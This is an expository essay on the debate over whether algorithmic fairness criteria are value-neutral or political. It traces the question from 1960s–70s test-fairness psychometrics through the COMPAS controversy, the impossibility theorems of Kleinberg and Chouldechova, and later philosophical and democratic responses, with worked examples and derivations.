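# The debate among fairness researchers over whether algorithmic fairness is value-neutral or political

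## The question and its precedent in test design

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions and decisions treat individuals and groups fairly. Courts, lenders and employers use statistical models to estimate who will reoffend, repay a loan or do well in a job. Researchers ask whether these models disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, a trait such as race or gender on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Much of their work consists of proposing fairness criteria (mathematical conditions for testing whether a score or decision rule is fair) and proving which criteria can hold at the same time.

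Fairness researchers disagree about what defining fairness involves. Some see it as mathematics that describes trade-offs and leaves the choice to others. Some think every definition contains a moral or political judgment. Others think the definitions distract from policy, where they believe the real decisions are made.

### The basic measures

In a hypothetical example, a court scores 100 defendants for risk before trial and flags 35 as high risk. Forty of the 100 later reoffend, including 25 of the 35 who were flagged.

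| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Rated low risk | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, here 40 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged as high risk, here 10 out of 60, or about 17 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are rated low risk, here 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent. Both error rates are calculated after sorting defendants by whether they reoffended. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants a different number, the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is 25 out of 35, or about 71 percent.

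To check for fairness, a researcher draws up one such table per group and compares them. Error rate balance holds when the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity holds when flagged people reoffend equally often in each group. Demographic parity holds when the same share of each group receives the decision, regardless of outcomes. Calibration applies to the score used to make the decision, and holds when people with the same score reoffend equally often, whatever their group. Each criterion sounds reasonable, and much of the argument about values starts from the fact that a model usually cannot meet them all.

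### What "value-neutral" could mean

Philosophers of science call a value epistemic if pursuing it leads toward truth. Fit with the evidence and internal consistency are epistemic values, while profit and party advantage are non-epistemic. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2024) gives the example of a cancer researcher who takes tobacco money and ignores evidence that would hurt the funder, letting a non-epistemic value influence the gathering of evidence. A result is value-neutral when it depends on no moral or political judgment, even if it depends on many judgments about evidence.

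Phillips-Brown considers an algorithmic system neutral only if values external to its aim play no role in how it produces its results. Most systems fail this test, Phillips-Brown argues, because their aims leave the results partly open. Suppose an agency wants software to sort foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return home. That aim does not settle whether "high" begins at 10 percent or at 50. Similarly, if a pre-trial score combines the risk of a new crime with the risk of a missed court date, someone has to decide how much of one risk offsets the other. Because designers have to fill these gaps with outside values, critics can sensibly object only to the choice of values. But they can object to outside values overriding the aim at all, since designers can avoid that.

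Neutrality in this sense differs slightly from freedom from moral and political values. By this definition, a search engine that aims only at relevance stops being neutral if it demotes pages for being false, even though truth is clearly an epistemic value. So the argument shows that an algorithm's aims don't settle every design choice. Showing that only a moral judgment can settle the rest takes further argument, although the foster care threshold seems to need little.

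Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, takes that step using what philosophers call inductive risk. Johnson asks whether even an ideal engineer, free of commercial pressure, could build a value-free algorithm. No amount of evidence proves a prediction, so someone must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Software that recognises human shapes 75 percent of the time may be good enough to switch on office lights, but that accuracy would be intolerable in a self-driving car. On this view, people who want courts to equalise false positive rates are arguing about how bad it is to wrongly flag Black defendants.

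In a second argument, adapted from the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson challenges the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. One example is simplicity, which seems purely epistemic. Researchers simplified the trials of the sleeping pill Ambien by ignoring average metabolic differences between the sexes, and for twenty years women received nearly twice the dose they should have. This is good evidence that a preference for simple models can have unequal effects, but weaker evidence that simplicity is itself a political value, since a more accurate model would also have prevented the error.

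Defenders of neutrality can reply, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey did in 1956, that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave others to act on them. Makers of risk scores can likewise say that they report a probability and the judge decides. Johnson responds that stating a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about it, and that the scores do sway judges. She adds that even if the reply worked, it would cover few deployed systems, because most classify people instead of only reporting probabilities. She seems right about deployed systems, but her argument does not apply to mathematical proofs. A theorem about which fairness criteria can be satisfied together is a deduction, so it carries no inductive risk, whatever values lead a researcher to prove it or an agency to apply it.

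### Three claims in one phrase

"Fairness is political" can mean any of the following:

1. Choosing a fairness criterion takes a value judgment.
2. That choice belongs to public politics and not to experts.
3. The field leans to one political side.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Johnson defends the claim about value judgments at length, but leaves the evaluation of algorithms to ethical theory and proposes ethical review boards like those that vet research on human subjects, which would consist largely of experts. Conversely, someone could believe that a single criterion is technically correct and still think that a legislature must adopt it before courts use it, because citizens are entitled to control how the state detains them. A field split evenly between left and right would still have to choose among criteria, and a field that leaned strongly one way could still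 produce proofs that its opponents accept. Surveys of researchers, or studies of what they publish, could support the claim about political leaning but could not show who ought to decide.

### The first round, 1966 to 1976

Researchers argued over most of these questions half a century before machine learning researchers did. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the dispute to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which barred racial discrimination in employment and in federally funded universities. Admission and hiring tests immediately came under suspicion, and psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, tried to define what made a test unfair.

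T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal answer. Colleges use a regression line, the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another, to predict an applicant's grades from a test score. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased against a group if the line fitted to all students together consistently predicts lower grades than the group's members earn, and biased in the group's favour if it consistently predicts higher ones. She compared Black and white students at three colleges and found no significant difference between the groups' lines at the two in the east. At the third, in the southwest, the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition it was slightly biased in their favour.

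This standard assumes that college grades are the right thing to predict and are themselves free of bias, although it looks purely epistemic because it only compares predictions with results. Robert Guion, who studied hiring, wrote in the same year that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence", and defined discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired. The technical approach did not satisfy everyone outside the profession. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969, as Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, demanded one in 1974 for tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias.

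Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still shut out a group whose members would often have succeeded. He proposed selecting from each group in proportion to its success rate, so if 50 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would do well, a college should admit from the two groups at rates in the ratio 50 to 80. In the terms of the table above, the number of people flagged divided by the number who reoffend (35/40) must be the same in each group. Thorndike considered fairness a property of how an institution uses a test, and he accepted different cutoffs for different groups to achieve it.

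Richard Darlington showed, also in 1971, how the two ideas conflict. He rewrote them as statements about correlations, numbers that measure how closely two quantities move together. Here *g* is the correlation between group membership and test score, *b* is the correlation between group membership and the outcome, and *v* is the correlation between score and outcome, which measures how well the test predicts. Darlington listed four candidate conditions for a fair test. The third column below shows them worked out for *b* = 0.2, the value he used in his graph, and *v* = 0.5.

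| Condition | Formula | Required *g* | Closest modern criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | *g* = *b*/*v* | 0.4 | Calibration |
| Thorndike's | *g* = *b* | 0.2 | None |
| Group has no effect on score beyond the outcome | *g* = *b* × *v* | 0.1 | Error rate balance |
| Score unrelated to group | *g* = 0 | 0 | Demographic parity |

Cleary's condition and Thorndike's agree only if *b*/*v* = *b*, which means that either the test predicts perfectly (*v* = 1) or the groups do not differ on the outcome (*b* = 0). The third condition agrees with both in the same cases, and the fourth agrees with the others only when *b* = 0. As a test gets worse at prediction, Cleary's condition requires a larger gap between the groups' scores, while the third condition requires a smaller one. When *v* is less than *b*, Cleary's condition requires a correlation above 1, so no test can satisfy it. Hutchinson and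 Mitchell note that the conditions match the modern criteria exactly only when the quantities follow a joint normal distribution.

Better test construction does not remove the problem, because a test can be free of measurement bias and still violate error rate balance. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, considered a test that measures the same trait in the same way in every group. If one group has a higher average on the trait and the spread is equal across groups, that group will generally have a lower false negative rate and a higher false positive rate.

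Darlington used his algebra to argue for replacing "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", which requires an institution to state how much it values admitting a member of a disadvantaged group. He measured this as the amount of predicted performance the institution would give up to do so, and called it *k*. Setting *k* to zero means selecting on predicted performance alone, so an institution that refuses to favour anyone has still chosen a value for *k*.

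*Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole's report for the American College Testing Program, shows most clearly how much the choice mattered. Cole added a criterion of her own, equal opportunity, which requires that applicants who would succeed have the same chance of admission whatever their group. (This is equal false negative rates, one half of error rate balance.) She then applied the rival rules to the same hypothetical applicants, 100 from a minority and 400 from the majority, competing for 100 places. One regression line fitted both groups, so the test was unbiased by Cleary's definition. About 31 percent of the minority applicants and 50 percent of the majority applicants would have succeeded if admitted.

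| Rule | Minority applicants admitted | Majority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike's | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole's equal opportunity | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington's, with *k* = 0.5 | 20% | 20% |

The data are identical in every row and give no reason to prefer one row over another, so choosing a criterion takes a value judgment. Cole wrote that each definition rests on different values, and then argued for her own. She held that prediction-based rules serve the institution, but that public colleges owe fairness to the applicant who could succeed. Across her five scenarios, moving from a rule based on Guion's definition to equal opportunity lowered the expected success rate of admitted applicants by at most seven percentage points, from 88 to 81 percent.

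Others in the profession were coming to the same view of the models. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, laid out four competing models in nontechnical language. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's "value system is deeply involved" in judging what counts as fair use of a test. Robert Linn, who had described what is now called predictive parity without endorsing it, wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly.

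In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an entire issue to the subject. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, set out error rate balance in full. They argued that group parity criteria were not viable and could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted selectors to maximise expected utility and to count reducing disadvantage as part of it. Hutchinson and Mitchell write that research on quantitative definitions seems to have stopped after that issue, because there was no clear way to tell when one of the competing definitions was preferable. Cole wrote in 2001 that three decades of research had supplied no analysis that could "unequivocally indicate fairness or unfairness", and that the profession and the public often disagreed about what fairness was.

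Some research on test fairness shifted to individual questions. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* gives a technical reason for this shift: regression can make a fair test look unfair if the outcome measure is biased. Without an outside outcome measure, researchers can still check whether people of equal ability are equally likely to answer a question correctly, but this check gives no guidance on whom to admit. Risk scores for defendants have the same problem with outcome measures, because the available records show rearrests, which are an imperfect measure of crimes.

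These papers contain little argument about who should choose a criterion. Darlington treated the balance between accuracy and cultural factors as a matter of policy, while Cole recommended that colleges and employers widely adopt her model. In 1981, officials at the United States Employment Services made such a choice without public debate when they began to rank job applicants by percentile within their own ethnic group, which comes close to imposing demographic parity. The practice, known as race-norming, was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

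## The proofs of 2016 and 2017 that fairness criteria conflict

The argument resumed in May 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that courts across the United States use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. The company Northpointe computes the score from a questionnaire that asks about prior arrests, crime among friends and family, employment, housing and drug use, but not about race. Scores run from 1 to 10, where 10 means the highest risk of reoffending.

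The news organisation ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. The table below uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, with scores above 4 treated as high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
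| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high score. Northpointe replied, with figures like those in the bottom row, that the score met predictive parity because flagged defendants of both races were arrested again about equally often. The company said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner", presumably because a judge does not yet know who will reoffend. ProPublica reviewed this reply and stood by its findings.

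Three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also criticized ProPublica's analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They complained that ProPublica had ignored the professional standards for detecting bias in educational tests. Using what is essentially Cleary's 1966 method, they compared the curve relating scores to outcomes in each group and found no significant difference. In the low-risk category, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again. The figures were 56 and 53 percent for medium risk, and 75 and 73 percent for high risk. COMPAS was therefore roughly calibrated, although the gap in the low-risk category is not trivial.

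Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When they flagged only the high scores, the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but the disparity remained. They added that some people would prefer this stricter cutoff because it flags fewer defendants, while people with little tolerance for crime would prefer the looser one. Although they called ProPublica's conclusions faulty, the choice of cutoff in their own account still depends on what someone wants from the score.

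### Why calibration and balance conflict

Both sides had described the data correctly. Within months, researchers proved that no redesign of COMPAS could have satisfied everyone as long as the base rates differed and prediction remained imperfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that state a probability between 0 and 1, and set three conditions:

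- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. Of those who score 0.3, for instance, 30 percent have it.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

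The two balance conditions extend error rate balance from yes-or-no flags to scores. Calibration and balance each have an intuitive defence. Without calibration, a judge has a reason to read the same score differently depending on a defendant's race. Without balance for the negative class, people in one group get higher scores although they have done nothing to warrant them.

The proof takes a few lines. In one group, let *p* be the base rate, *x* the average score of people without the outcome, and *y* the average score of people with it. If ten people score 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and by calibration three of them have the outcome. The same holds at every score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of people with the outcome, and the group's average score is *p*. That average is also a weighted mix of *x* and *y*:

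(1 − *p*) × *x* + *p* × *y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*)

Dividing by 1 − *p* gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). The balance conditions require both groups to share the same *x* and *y*. If their base rates differ, this is possible only when *y* = 1, which makes *x* = 0. Everyone with the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

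Suppose that Black and white defendants who reoffend both have an average risk score of 0.6. At Broward County's base rates, a calibrated score must then average 0.42 for Black defendants who do not reoffend and 0.26 for white defendants who do not.

All three conditions can therefore hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, the same two exceptions that Darlington's algebra produced in 1971. Even with equal base rates, a score does not necessarily meet all three. A score that assigns everyone the base rate does so but is useless, and the most accurate calibrated score may still violate balance.

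The conflict remains even if fairness is only approximate. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as violations of the three conditions shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to one of the two exceptions. In the Broward County example, narrowing the gap between 0.42 and 0.26 to 0.02 while keeping balance for the positive class would require people who reoffend to have an average score of at least 0.95, which would take far more accuracy than COMPAS has.

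The proof does not depend on computers or crime. A judge who estimates risks by intuition faces the same limits, and so does a doctor testing for a disease that more women than men carry.

### The same conflict for yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a matching result for flags, where the conflict is between predictive parity and error rate balance. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend. Correctly flagged people make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of a group, and wrongly flagged people make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. For each correctly flagged person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged ones. Setting the two counts of wrongly flagged people equal and dividing by 1 − *p* gives:

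FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the hypothetical court with 100 defendants, this is 40/60 × 10/25 × 25/40 = 10/60, the false positive rate of about 17 percent.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the term *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ between them. With the Broward County base rates of 51 and 39 percent, and an illustrative PPV of 0.6 and FNR of 0.3 in both groups, the false positive rates are about 49 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants. A score of this accuracy that meets predictive parity would therefore be expected to produce a large part of the disparity that ProPublica reported.

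The disparity can still cause harm. Chouldechova imagined a rule under which flagged defendants get the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Under this rule, the racial gap in average sentences among people who would not reoffend equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap in false positive rates. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, she found that Black defendants who did not reoffend still had 1.72 times the odds of a high score compared with white defendants who did not reoffend.

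A designer can give up equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or predictive parity, with very different consequences. To keep predictive parity while lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate, a court would have to accept a false negative rate of around 70 percent for Black defendants, and so treat most of those who reoffend as low risk. Chouldechova suggested that relaxing predictive parity may be better, at least in some cases, for instance by using a different cutoff for each race. Even small differences in positive predictive value between the groups would allow a wide range of error rates.

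### Who should choose

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to recommend how to handle the conflict. But they called their three conditions "natural" and concluded that critics can almost always find natural grounds for calling a risk score biased. That conclusion requires a judgment about which conditions matter, and that judgment cannot be derived from the algebra. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and warned that a score can meet a fairness criterion and still do harm, depending on how courts use it.

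Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, went further and proposed a division of labour between researchers and stakeholders. They defined five kinds of fairness, including demographic parity, error rate balance and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, and a sixth, "total fairness", that combines them all and cannot be achieved in practice. Under their proposal, researchers would build tools that make the trade-offs explicit and adjustable, and stakeholders would then decide, for example, how many additional crimes they would accept for a given gain in fairness. They called these questions matters of values, law and the political process, and "not matters of science".

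The claim that choosing a fairness criterion takes a value judgment is separate from the claim that the choice belongs to public politics. The 2016 and 2017 theorems don't support the second claim, since they are equally consistent with leaving the choice to a judge or an ethics board.

The division is also hard to maintain, as Berk and colleagues' own illustration suggests. They built separate forecasts of violent crime for 13,396 Black and 6,604 white offenders awaiting a release decision. They optimised the white forecast first, then tuned the Black one until predictions of no violent arrest were about equally accurate, at 93 percent for Black offenders and 94 percent for white offenders. The false positive rates were then 24 percent for Black offenders and 2 percent for white offenders.

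Berk and colleagues present this as an example of the trade-off, but much of the gap comes from the choice of target. About 94 percent of the white offenders had no later arrest for violence, so a forecast that cleared all of them would have been 94 percent accurate. Only 89 percent of the Black offenders had none, so reaching 93 percent accuracy meant flagging many of them. They recognise that deciding whose accuracy should serve as the benchmark is a policy problem, but here the researchers had to settle it before they could show stakeholders any trade-off.

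A follow-up, *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), with Berk as corresponding author, aims for a politically acceptable tool rather than a fair one. It would accommodate stakeholders' claims "even if they are unsupported by the facts". This lets politics influence how evidence is treated as well as which values are chosen, and the theorems don't require that.

### Whether every criterion matters

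Researchers soon used the theorems in arguments about the politics of fairness, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan did in a 2018 tutorial. But the theorems force a difficult choice only if fairness requires each criterion, since a criterion with no moral importance can be violated without moral loss. Long (2020) noted in *Fairness in machine learning* that talk of a "fairness tradeoff" assumes that both sides matter, and argued against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

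The philosopher Brian Hedden made a broader case in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who are randomly given coins and then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its probability of landing heads. An algorithm uses that probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. The algorithm does not use the rooms, and no other method could predict better, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

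Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm's results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
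| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The rooms differ because the coins in room A are more lopsided and so easier to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel had raised a related objection to error rate balance in 2018. The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden examined, all except calibration. Hedden argues that a criterion is not a requirement of fairness if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it. This argument counts against Northpointe's defence, which relied on predictive parity, as much as against ProPublica's accusation, which relied on error rate balance. Only the calibration test that Flores and colleagues ran is unaffected.

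If Hedden is right, the theorems pose no moral dilemma, because only one of the conflicting conditions is required for fairness. He does not conclude that COMPAS is fair, since he thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness and violations of the other criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong. His claim also covers only predictions and leaves open what institutions do with them. A court could apply different risk thresholds to different groups, or a legislature could pay reparations, without changing the score. He even accepts that designers sometimes have good reason to alter a fair algorithm because of its consequences.

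The argument starts from the moral judgment that the coin algorithm treats everyone fairly. Most readers will probably agree, but no statistic establishes it. So Hedden offers a way to avoid trade-offs between criteria, but not a value-neutral way to choose one.

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints, as Hertweck (2023) presents their position. A coin's label gives its own chances, while COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk partly from the behaviour of friends and family. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has a history of oppression and influences the traits that go into a score, but he replies that a single counterexample refutes a necessary condition. That is correct for a condition meant to apply to every prediction, but it leaves open whether predictions about people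 in court could require equal error rates. Anyone who thinks so still has to explain why, and could plausibly start with Chouldechova's point about longer sentences for people who would not reoffend.

Other critics question calibration, the criterion that Hedden keeps. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, treat the choice between calibration and equal error rates as a question for moral philosophy.

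Another problem is that everyone belongs to many groups. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. ProPublica found that 61 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, so someone has to decide which groups count. Calibrating by sex may also mean giving different scores to a man and a woman with identical answers. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. Hedden also sees this tension, and would rather use group membership than give up calibration.

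Weakening the criteria can also remove the conflict. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which is compatible with error rate balance outside trivial cases. The impossibility therefore depends on how strict the requirement is. Whether the weaker condition preserves what people valued in calibration is again a moral question.

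### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

The base rates in the COMPAS dispute are rates of new arrests, and the police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes, so some people in the data who appear not to have reoffended probably did. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reported an important problem in how ProPublica built its two-year files. The proofs hold for any recorded outcome, but these problems with the data affect what the proofs imply about Broward County.

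Suppose that 60 percent of Black defendants and 60 percent of white defendants reoffend, but the police catch 85 percent of the Black reoffenders and 65 percent of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the same as in Broward County, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. The criteria would conflict for predictions of arrest, but not necessarily for predictions of crime. A score calibrated to arrests would be miscalibrated for crime, because white defendants would reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same score.

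## Two responses from 2018 and their later revisions

At computer science conferences in 2018, researchers drew different lessons from the growing number of fairness criteria. Arvind Narayanan welcomed the variety because he thought each criterion reflected something people value. In *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel of Stanford University warned that nearly all the prominent criteria can do serious harm when designers build systems to satisfy them. Both sides later revised their positions.

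### Different definitions for different interests

A 2017 summary by Mitchell and Shadlen listed 19 definitions of fairness, and Narayanan's 2018 tutorial, *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*, brought the count to 21. Narayanan saw the definitions as attempts to make technical sense of people's complex and changing understanding of fairness. He rejected the conclusion a mathematician might draw from their number, that nobody has found the right one yet. He told computer scientists to celebrate the proliferation and stop looking for "one true definition", because "technical considerations cannot adjudicate moral debates".

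He connected the definitions to the people a risk score affects. In Wong's account of the talk in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, judges and parole officers want a score to flag only people who will reoffend, and they don't want the prediction to use race directly. Defendants worry about being wrongly labelled medium or high risk, and those from minority groups want to be no more likely than others to be mislabelled this way. On this account, Northpointe's predictive parity serves the judge and ProPublica's error rates serve the defendant, so the impossibility theorems describe a conflict of interests that better mathematics cannot remove.

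The criteria match people's interests only loosely, though. A defendant who would not reoffend wants a low chance of detention, which is different from wanting the same chance as someone in another group. A court could equalise false positive rates by wrongly detaining more white defendants, without making any Black defendant better off.

Narayanan wanted the trade-offs to reach people outside computer science. He compared them to trolley problems, puzzles about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and hoped ethicists would connect the trade-offs to theories of justice. He also wanted policymakers to understand the stakes of choosing, for instance, between demographic parity and equal error rates. A viewer's notes on the talk, also titled *21 fairness definitions and their politics*, list three reasons he gave for differing base rates: biased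 measurement, historical prejudice and intrinsic differences. The cause plausibly matters for what a court should do, but the fairness criteria are the same in all three cases.

Trade-offs can deserve wide attention even if experts decide in the end, so this argument stops short of giving the choice to the public.

### Wong's democratic procedure

Wong (2020) argues that the public should have a say in choosing a fairness measure. Treating fairness as a technical problem only works if people already agree on what is fair, and Wong thinks they disagree about the underlying values. Anti-discrimination law could supply a definition, but it changes slowly, and algorithms can disadvantage groups that the law does not protect. Any measure also puts someone at risk, since defendants may be wrongly detained under one measure, while another may lead courts to release more dangerous people and expose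 the public to violence. Wong appeals to the "all-affected principle" in democratic theory, which holds that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it.

For the procedure, Wong borrows from Norman Daniels and James Sabin, who studied how health systems should set limits when they cannot pay for every treatment and patients reasonably disagree about priorities. Adapted to algorithms, their framework has four conditions:

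- **Publicity:** decision-makers publish the measure they chose and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language whom the algorithm affects and how.
- **Relevance:** the reasons must be ones that fair-minded people could accept. Wong prefers a stricter version by Badano, under which decision-makers look for the option most acceptable to the people who like it least.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it.
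- **Regulation:** public agencies enforce the other conditions, including on private companies.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked crowdsourced participants which features an algorithm could fairly use, and built the algorithm around their answers. Wong objects that such a vote is not enough, because it adds up preferences without requiring anyone to give reasons or respond to them.

Wong's case for public choice depends on a moral premise, the all-affected principle. The procedure isn't neutral either, because Badano's condition forbids decision-makers from overriding the claims of vulnerable people for the sake of overall efficiency, which rules out some ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Wong also assumes that the competing preferences are all morally justifiable. Someone persuaded by Hedden that fairness does not require equal error rates would dispute that.

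In the manuscript, Wong calls algorithmic fairness "first and foremost" a political problem and treats the technical task as secondary. Wong aims more modestly in the published abstract to "foreground the political dimension". It is also unclear how much democracy would help. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, notes that "democratizing AI" has several meanings and that researchers have barely explored how far it can reduce injustice.

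### The case for one risk threshold

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) wanted to replace the popular criteria with a rule that practitioners had long used. Under this rule, a court estimates each person's risk as accurately as it can, using protected attributes if they help, and then applies the same risk threshold to everyone.

The threshold depends on the costs and benefits of detention. Let *r* be the probability that a defendant commits a violent crime if released, *c* the cost of detaining the defendant, and *b* the benefit of preventing the crime. The expected benefit of detention is *r* × *b*, so detention is worthwhile on average when *r* × *b* is greater than *c*, which means *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, the court should detain people whose risk is above 50 percent. If it is worth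 four times the cost, the threshold falls to 25 percent. When *b* and *c* are the same for everyone, a court using any other kind of rule could switch to a single threshold and detain fewer people with no loss of public safety.

This rule conflicts with the idea that fair algorithms should ignore protected attributes. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so COMPAS overstated women's risk in Broward County. Women with a score of 7 there reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that applied one cutoff to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk. By taking sex into account, it could detain fewer people, particularly women, without increasing crime. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved the practice in 2016 because it improves accuracy.

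The rule also conflicts with equal error rates. Suppose a court uses a 50 percent threshold for two groups of 100 people, in which everyone has either a 20 percent or a 60 percent risk:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People at 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| People at 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
| People who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Detained people who would not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
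| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The court treats people at equal risk equally, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in group 1. The whole difference comes from the larger number of people at 60 percent risk in that group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a court holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but an error rate also averages over people far from it.

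Equalising the false positive rates would mean treating people at equal risk differently. The court could detain 20 of the low-risk people in group 2, of whom 16 would not have reoffended. This would harm group 2 and do nothing for group 1. Or it could release about 33 of the high-risk people in group 1, of whom about 20 would reoffend. With a 50 percent threshold, society values preventing 20 crimes as much as avoiding 40 detentions, so avoiding only 33 would be a net loss. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that most victims of violent crime know the offender, so much of the harm from these crimes would fall on group 1's own community.

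They found the same pattern in the Broward County data, where police arrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants again for violent offences. Starting from a 25 percent threshold, the least costly way to equalise false positive rates was to use thresholds of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its discussion makes sense only in this order.)

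A lower false positive rate can even be a sign of worse treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by giving some low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the estimates for Black defendants were barely better than chance. In another of their examples, police start arresting Black people with a low risk of violence for minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial. If this added 60 people who would not reoffend to group 1 in the table, the group's false positive rate would fall from 33 to 17 percent, although nobody would be better off.

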